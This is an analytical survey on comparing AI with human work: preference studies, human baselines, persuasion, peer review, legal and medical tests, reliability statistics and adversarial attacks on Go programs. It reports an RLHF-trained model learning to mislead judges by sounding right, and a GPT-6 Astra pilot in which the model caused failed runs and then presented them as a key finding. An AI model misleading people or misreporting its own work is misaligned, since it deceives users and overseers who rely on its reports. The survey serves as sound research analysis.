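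Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they report that the training software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage. A model trained this way could not learn to answer most questions correctly, but it could still earn more reward by sounding right.

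The team then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

The team had made those changes at the same time, so it also ran a version that brought back the missing-text problem but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the model needed the full text to learn the task. When the team reran the original setup, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. That didn't happen in this version, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for that pattern.

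Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so although their improved model was right more often, nobody knows whether people would have found its remaining mistakes easier or harder to catch. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward model. For programming, they checked the code and found that it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training.

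Wen and colleagues told Fluri and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because real judges often can't read everything either. That is true of some judging, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention that its reward models lacked the passage. Its human results are still evidence that a model rewarded for sounding right can become more convincing to people when it is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward model have the information they need. Fluri and colleagues agree that the danger is real and note that products trained on their own users' feedback have already learned to mislead people.

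### Trained writers and general readers

Expert judges don't always prefer human work. In translation, professionals tended to rate human work more highly than crowdworkers did, but in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation, expert judges ended up preferring the AI.

Twenty-eight writers from leading American MFA programmes each imitated well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro in excerpts of up to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. In the first test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The second test used copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on books by 30 living authors. The training data excluded the passages the writers had been asked to recreate.

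The writers also served as judges, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI. The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
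| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The result for fine-tuned AI is strong evidence within its scope, because the people it was compared with were skilled, had as much time as they wanted, and lost in blind comparisons judged by their peers. The experts preferred the AI by a smaller margin on quality than on style, with a 95% range of about 52% to 63% for quality. They agreed with each other about quality more in this test than in the first (a kappa of 0.67, up from 0.41).

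The result still concerns only short imitations. The fine-tuned models had learned from each author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they already knew. The comparison also rests on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human ones. The AI won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers made seven-eighths of those judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

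Fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the AI harder to recognize. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first test, the higher Pangram scored an excerpt's likelihood of being AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it. This link was much weaker among general readers. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' preferences. The writers may have disliked other features of the prose, or they may have recognized AI writing and marked it down for that reason.

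Labels alone can change how people judge a passage. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages with no labels, with correct labels, or with labels that presented AI writing as human. They favoured writing they believed a person wrote. Hiding the labels may not remove this bias when experienced readers can guess from the style whether AI wrote a passage. Fine-tuning could therefore have improved the writing and removed a penalty for seeming AI-written, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

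### When the judge is an AI

AI judges are cheap enough to make thousands of comparisons, but their verdicts can depend on who they are told wrote a text. *The human-authorship halo* also tested 13 AI models, and as a group they favoured passages labelled as human-written even more strongly than people did.

When texts aren't labeled as human or AI, software can prefer the AI-written ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines search models, which rank passages by how well they answer a query. Models trained on examples of relevant passages preferred AI-written passages to their human-written counterparts on most datasets, even when the AI versions were longer and length counted against them. Some models had little or no such preference before this training. Training can therefore create a preference for AI writing that nobody intended.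 The size of the effect may not carry over to a chatbot that picks the better of two essays, because that is a different task.

The criteria that an AI judge applies can also bias its judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. These criteria increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause the problem, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A developer who tells an AI judge to reward supportive answers should therefore check whether it also rewards agreement with false claims.

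### When preference is the right measure

Comparisons by people who understand the work can capture quality that a checklist misses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks. Practising lawyers compared the results in pairs and also scored them against detailed criteria written by legal experts. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while rankings from the scores averaged 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the scoring.

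The intended order is only a stand-in for quality, because the researchers created it by varying the model's instructions. If the versions meant to be better were also longer, the lawyers could have recognized them partly by length. Even so, the size of the gap suggests experienced lawyers notice strengths and weaknesses that are hard to list in advance.

Preference is the right measure when the aim is to please readers and the judges resemble the people who will read the work. A publisher that wants to know which short passages general readers enjoy can rely on their 70% preference for fine-tuned AI, even though those readers often disagree with one another. A literary magazine might care more about the trained writers' 58%. Bold text is also an improvement when it helps someone find an answer faster.

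Preference is a poor measure of whether a medical answer is correct or a program is free of bugs, unless the judges have the knowledge and time to check. Advice is harder to classify, because people can judge at once whether they like it but may not learn for weeks whether it was good. Researchers could ask them to rate it again after they have acted on it.

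## What changes when people get time, pay and practice?

Better judges can make a comparison fairer, but they can't improve the human work they judge. Nobody paid or instructed the Reddit posters whose summaries lost to OpenAI's models, and DeepMind's Atari tester had only about two hours to practise each game. They might have done much better with more time, an incentive or some preparation.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people some of these advantages. The AI usually still won, though sometimes by a smaller margin. The people in these studies are not known to have supplied the examples the models learned from, so the results don't show whether a model can outperform its own demonstrators.

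### How human baselines go wrong

A human baseline is people's score on a test that researchers also give to a model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that, by convention, a machine learning problem counts as solved once the best system, working alone, beats this baseline. A weak baseline can therefore make a problem look solved too early.

Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025 and found widespread problems. According to the summary in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models did not always take the same test, and studies left out the uncertainty in their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, also cites Wei and colleagues when it warns that developers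 may report that a model scored above the human average without defining how expert those humans were.

Under STREAM, developers should also explain how they elicited human performance and how the human test differed from the AI's. Elicitation is whatever testers do to bring out a person's or model's ability, such as giving people pay, time and practice. Developers often work hard to elicit a model's ability by improving the prompt or adding tools, and they should describe that too. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

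These rules cover only what developers disclose. A developer could follow all of them and still compare its model with bored volunteers, but readers would be able to tell.

Romero and colleagues would replace "human level" with a scale based on the whole world's population. If a share p of all people could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the factor by which each level is rarer than the one below. With B = 10, a question that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers have a language model adjust scores from existing tests for differences in age, schooling, language and so on. A scale like this would make clear which humans a model had beaten. But it estimates how people would do under exam conditions, so it would not show how many could answer the question with an afternoon and a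 library.

### Champion debaters against AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people with increasing skill and preparation. Members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

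| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation and practice | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | Four days' notice, three hours' practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about eight hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
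| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | About 16 hours' paid research and seven hours' practice in total | 9.7 |
| AI | | | 12.9 to 13.9, depending on the analysis |

The AI was compared with the debaters, who had no known role in training the models. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted to use the policy positions they expected to argue best. The top four people in each group except the ordinary crowdworkers won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8.50 per conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

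The AI's lead was 8.2 points over the ordinary crowdworkers and 4.6 points over the debaters. A study that recruited only crowdworkers would have found an advantage nearly twice as large as one that recruited only debaters. The experiment can't separate the effect of skill from that of pay and preparation, because the groups differed in all of these. High pay evidently wasn't enough by itself, since the canvassers earned by far the most per hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations, yet were less persuasive than the debaters. The canvassers had no practice in the chat program, and much of their experience was presumably in person.

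Averages can hide exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's level, and the highest was 9.9 points. These estimates are rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, and the method pulls them towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly higher than the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

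### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters who came back for coaching spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written.

Coaching made the debaters' messages 19% longer and led them to make 54% more factual claims per conversation. But they became only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance (the 95% range is −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over them went from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each experiment estimated separately.

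The researchers also held the AI to roughly the same reply length and speed as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, whereas debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6, which rules out anything like the original lead.

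Restricting the AI showed that its advantage came from how much it could say in the time available, rather than how well it argued in a short message. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restriction. People who talked to the restricted AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned each about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood were lower by about half as much.

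Across all the groups, the number of claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. After adjusting for this number, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. Accurate claims were not noticeably more persuasive than inaccurate ones. But the link between claims and persuasion is only an association, and conversations with many claims may also have other features that persuade people. The researchers also restricted length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

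Even the restricted AI used more words than the coached debaters, because its conversations had more exchanges. It averaged 6.4 exchanges of 55 words, or about 350 words, while the debaters averaged 4.7 exchanges of 59 words, or about 280. The debaters may therefore have been slightly more persuasive per word.

A campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down, so the result at full speed matters more in practice. But the chat program also slowed people down. It blocked pasting and did not let them start typing until the other person had replied. Campaign volunteers could paste in good answers prepared in advance, which would let them make many more claims per minute. The experiment shows that AI beats people who have done hours of research but must compose every message on the spot.

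In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, the other person could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donations are a better measure than stated opinions because they cost people something. But the sums were small, and the result may not carry over to large or regular donations.

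The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Peer reviewers at their best

Academic journals usually ask researchers to review each other's papers without pay, and the quality of the reviews varies widely. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, looked for unusually good human reviews to compare with AI reviews. They used rapidPeer, a service that began at Harvard and gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well and told that good reviews will probably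 lead to more work. Reviewers read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

The comparison covered all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, with 134 human reviews. The human reviews were used for comparison, and nothing suggests that the model had learned from them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review of each paper using the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. It wrote another using web access and instructions designed for AI, and searched the web about 12 times per review. The researchers did not generate many reviews and pick the best, which OpenAI had done with WebGPT's answers.

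GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews. It first selected the topics relevant to each paper, without access to either review, so that reviews of a paper with no figures would not be judged on how they discussed figures. It then compared the two reviews on those topics. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which reviews AI had written.

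The AI won by wide margins on every criterion. Its reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because AI judges can favour AI writing, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test the effect, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The editors' verdicts matter most because they don't depend on an AI judge.

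Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The rapidPeer reviewers were probably at least as careful as those at the two journals, so weaker human reviews are unlikely to explain the AI's clearer win. A better model more plausibly explains it, though the studies also judged the reviews differently.

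Another test, from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), compared AI with the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's full review was as good as or better than that reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. If a paper has three human reviewers and the AI is exactly as good as each of them, the AI will come first only a quarter of the time. A score near 50% against the best of several people can therefore mean that the AI is better than a typical reviewer.

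King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's suggestions led to better papers, or what would happen to a field if every journal switched to AI reviews. If one model reviewed everything, it would miss the same kinds of problems in every paper, whereas different human reviewers miss different ones. The rapidPeer reviewers were also told to help the author improve the paper, not to decide whether a journal should publish it, so the result is weaker evidence about that decision.

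### Law professors in office hours

The human experts in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) had much less time. Sixteen American professors who taught contract law from the same textbook wrote 40 questions that a student might ask after class, then answered one another's questions. Finally, without knowing who had written the answers, they chose from each pair the one they would rather give a student.

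The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, for example because they were misleading, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers adjusted the AI's answers to match the length and structure of the human ones. The study compared the AI with the professors but did not train it on their answers.

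The professors had to answer as they would in person. Nyarko explains in the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the team gave them limited time and asked them not to do any background research. He also thinks the AI's answers were often better because they were more complete, covering exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions, while the professors tended to go straight to the point.

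More time might have made the professors' answers more complete. A professor who could consult the textbook for half an hour would probably remember more exceptions and make fewer mistakes. The study therefore shows that AI gives better quick answers than most of these professors, but not that it would beat a carefully researched answer. The textbook made little difference to the AI. Boston reports in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* that Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the textbook, won 74.8% of its comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not, won 75.9%.

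The professors also varied widely around the average. According to Boston, the weakest won 3% of comparisons with the AI and the strongest won 51%. Colleagues flagged between 1% and 40% of a professor's answers as harmful, depending on the professor. The AI would usually give a student a better answer than a randomly chosen professor would, but this isn't true of the strongest professor. All 16 professors preferred the AI's answers overall, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiastic judges.

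The study did not test whether students learn more from the AI. A complete answer may be harder for a beginner to follow than a short one, and professors can ask what the student has misunderstood before replying.

### Doctors with and without reference materials

Microsoft changed the conditions for doctors between two versions of the same research. In both, doctors and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

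In the 2025 version, doctors could not consult reference materials, and they correctly diagnosed about 20% of the cases, compared with about 80% for the AI. In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, doctors could use reference materials. They got 36% of the very hard cases right, and the AI got 83%.

The gap narrowed from about 60 percentage points to 47. Reference materials probably account for some of the doctors' improvement, but comparing two separate tests can't show how much. The newer result is more useful because doctors can look things up at work, and a test that bans this partly measures memory instead of diagnosis.

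The *Science* study still set the doctors a difficult task. They were generalists, who in practice could refer a baffling patient to a specialist or discuss the case with a colleague. On more typical emergency cases, they got 47% right and the AI got 80%. That 33-point lead is better evidence about ordinary medicine than the AI's lead on the journal's puzzles. These doctors, too, are not known to have taught the AI.

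### A full day's professional work

The professionals in GDPval had far longer than the law professors, about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for some. They wrote the tasks and supplied the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. OpenAI paid them well and put each task through an average of five human reviews. GDPval compared the models with these professionals, who had no known role in training them. The professionals may have had an advantage over the AI because they knew exactly what they had in mind for each task.

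Other professionals from the same occupation judged the results, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. Most preference studies can't take nearly that much care, but the judges still often disagreed.

The judges were only partly blinded to who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. A judge who recognized the AI might have rated its work lower or higher as a result, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

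Models, like people, do better work under better conditions. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 first produced had stray black squares in them, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then told it to check its work carefully, including by looking at images of the finished pages. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. A fair comparison should therefore describe how the researchers helped both the AI and the people.

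Other faults were more basic. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide files they had promised, ignored the supplied data or used the wrong format. Claude had the highest score, but the most common reason for its losses was also a failure to follow the instructions fully.

Scores have risen quickly since the original test, in which the best model matched or beat the professionals just under half the time. Again counting ties as wins, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies have released stronger models since. On well-defined tasks, the best models now usually produce work that professionals consider at least as good as what an experienced colleague did in a day.

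### When hurried work is the right comparison

Giving people ideal conditions can also make a test less realistic. For example, a student who stops a professor after class gets a quick answer from memory, and few journals choose and pay their reviewers as carefully as rapidPeer does. A law school that wants to know whether an AI tutor would give better answers than students get now should compare it with those answers, however rushed they are.

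Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar argument about political persuasion. Whether persuasive AI leaves voters better informed depends partly on what it replaces. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI that makes some false claims could still be an improvement.

This is a good argument for comparing AI with ordinary work when someone is deciding whether to replace that work. But a study has to reproduce ordinary work accurately, including people's freedom to take longer when they need to. Suppose a professor's quick answers are right 80% of the time, and she is unsure about half of the ones she gets wrong. If she looks those up and emails the student the right answer later, she will be right 90% of the time. An AI that is right 85% of the time would beat her in a test that demands an immediate answer, but not in her actual job.

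Comparing AI with ordinary work also treats poor working conditions as fixed. A journal that can afford to change its system might use AI reviews, or it might pay people to write better ones. Comparing AI with its current reviewers would not help it choose between these options. King and Worthington's test is more informative because it compares AI with the kind of work that better pay and careful selection can produce. An AI that beats excellent reviewers will very probably beat ordinary ones too, as long as the judges apply the same criteria to both. But beating hurried reviewers doesn't show that an AI would beat excellent ones, so it can't support a claim that AI is superhuman.

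An AI can also be useful without beating anyone. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. In the simplest case, with one attempt and ignoring the time the model takes,

expected time = time to check + (1 − share of results that are good enough) × time to do the task

Suppose checking the model's result takes one hour, doing the task takes seven, and 48% of the results are good enough. The expected time is 1 + 0.52 × 7, or about 4.6 hours, which is more than two hours less than doing the task without the model. The professional would save time on average as long as more than one result in seven was good enough. This assumes that the professional notices when a result isn't good enough, which is much harder when the errors are subtle.

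When people can work with AI, the relevant comparison is between a person who uses it and a person who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to test people and AI together much more often, because tests of AI alone don't measure that difference. They cite research in which people working with AI assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. They also cite a study in which expert writers produced worse work when a model wrote the main draft, apparently because they stuck too closely to it.

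As more people use AI at work, unaided human work will become less representative of ordinary work. A model could outperform professionals working without AI and still add little to what professionals already produce with an older model. Researchers can avoid choosing a human comparison group by grading AI against a fixed standard. Hong did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

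## Does beating people on average show superhuman reliability?

An AI can win most of its comparisons with people and still fail in ways that almost no person would, as Anthropic's assistant did when it agreed that five is greater than seven. To be superhumanly reliable, an AI would have to fail less often and less badly than the best people across every situation it will face. Serious failures are usually rare, so win rates are a poor way to detect them.

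### How a win rate hides rare failures

Suppose one AI wins 70% of its comparisons with people. Another does just as well on 98% of tasks, but fails badly on the other 2% and loses those comparisons. The second AI's win rate is

0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 0% = 68.6%

The two win rates differ by 1.4 percentage points. In a study of 500 pairs, the standard error of a 70% win rate is about 2.0 points, so sampling error would obscure the difference. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 23,000 pairs for each AI.

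The more dangerous AI can have the higher win rate. An AI that fails badly on 5% of tasks and wins 75% of the rest wins 71.3% overall. A buyer who looked only at win rates would choose it over an AI that wins 70% and never fails badly.

The 2026 survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software) are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose an ordinary loss wastes $10 and happens on 30% of tasks, while one task in 1,000 ends in a catastrophic failure that costs $100,000. Ordinary losses then cost an average of $3 per task, and catastrophic failures cost an average of $100. The catastrophic failures account for 97% of the total cost but lower the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

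### How many clean trials it takes

Researchers can look for failures directly, but finding none proves less than it seems to. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If a model completed all 220 of GDPval's public tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/220, or one in 73, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a serious failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and researchers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

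Some industries require far greater reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also work out how each component could fail and what would follow. This is much harder with a neural network, because nobody designed its parts to do separate jobs.

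The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the system's eventual use. Testing it on thirty thousand polite, well-worded questions would establish little about how reliably it answers confused or hostile ones.

### People fail too

An AI that gives harmful advice once in 1,000 legal questions is more reliable than a lawyer who does so once in 100, but less reliable than one who does so once in 10,000. Showing superhuman reliability therefore requires measuring the human failure rate too, which few studies do. One exception is the study in which contract law professors flagged harmful answers from both the AI and their colleagues.

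Measuring both failure rates takes a lot of work. If people fail on 1% of tasks and an AI fails on 0.5%, researchers need to test each on more than 6,000 tasks to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

The same failure rate can also have different consequences. If two people each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000. Two copies of one model may miss the same 1%, so the second copy catches none of the errors the first missed.

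### How a superhuman Go program lost to a weak opponent

The clearest evidence that a system can be strong on average but unreliable comes from Go. KataGo, a freely available program that learned through self-play like AlphaGo Zero, plays far better than any human when it searches ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it.

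The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights. Their attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves, so the training rewarded whatever beat KataGo, even if it was poor Go. When the program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program first trained against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

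The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Wang and colleagues easily removed this weakness by stopping KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

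A new attacker, trained against the protected version, found a more serious flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

The table shows how the attacker did as KataGo searched more. A visit is one step of the search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

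| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (protected version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (protected version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (ordinary version) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million (ordinary version) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (ordinary version) | 50 | 72% |

KataGo beats professional Go players, but it loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat. More search helps KataGo against the attacker, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

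People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These rates are low, but ordinary amateurs would expect to win almost no games against such opponents.

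### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with these rings. These games made up only 0.08% of its self-play, but by May 2023 a new version using just 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

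Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. For the second, they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network instead combines information from small neighbouring areas step by step, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might cause the blind spot.

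| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
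| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of games exploited a flaw unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. During the arms race, each defender also learned to beat the attackers it had already met in more than 95% of games, given enough search. But the defenders did not learn to handle new rings, even though these looked much like the old ones to a person and were just as easy for a person to handle. The researcher-trained attackers also took much less compute to train than the defenders they beat, and the one that won 81% used less than 5% as much.

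The vision transformer lost too, so the network design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. They think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

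### Does a contrived opponent count?

These attacks arguably have little to do with normal use. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaws before. For someone reviewing their own games, KataGo still evaluates almost any position far better than a human teacher, and it is fair to call it superhuman in ordinary matches.

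This reply holds when nobody gains from finding a failure and the inputs resemble those in the tests. People who want a summary of a news article, for example, are not trying to make the model fail.

Beating people on average doesn't show reliability when someone can profit from the system's mistakes, as with a fraud detector, a trading program or an agent that reads messages from strangers. An input that causes a failure may turn up only once in a million cases of ordinary use, so random testing would rarely reveal it, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time. Finding the ring strategy for beating Go programs took a great deal of computing, but a skilled player could then learn it from game records.

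People also have weaknesses, which con artists exploit, so a fair comparison would put people under attack too. In Go, at least, people do much better. Even novices can learn to defend against the ring strategy from a short explanation, whereas a program with fixed weights will keep losing to it until someone retrains the program. Based on this difference, Tseng and colleagues set the standard that a robust program should never make a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and none of the defended programs met it.

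It is debatable how much this implies about other kinds of AI. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to make AI robust, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the program trains against an opponent, and it plays far better than people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play causes the weakness, a language model that learned from millions of writers may not share it, though it could have others. The method behind the poker program Libratus may also be more robust than ordinary self-play.

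### Better than a person, or good enough?

A model's work can be better than a person's and still be unusable, because the person's work may not have been good enough either. Epoch AI avoids this problem when it tests models on its own work by grading them against the standard it expects of employees.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, from October 2026, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. The models had about as much context as a new employee, their own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

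A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The researchers would have rejected every one of these deliverables or sent it back for revision, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed.

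Among newer models tested in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Hong reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data center, so a model can match the person it is compared with and still fall short of what an employer wants.

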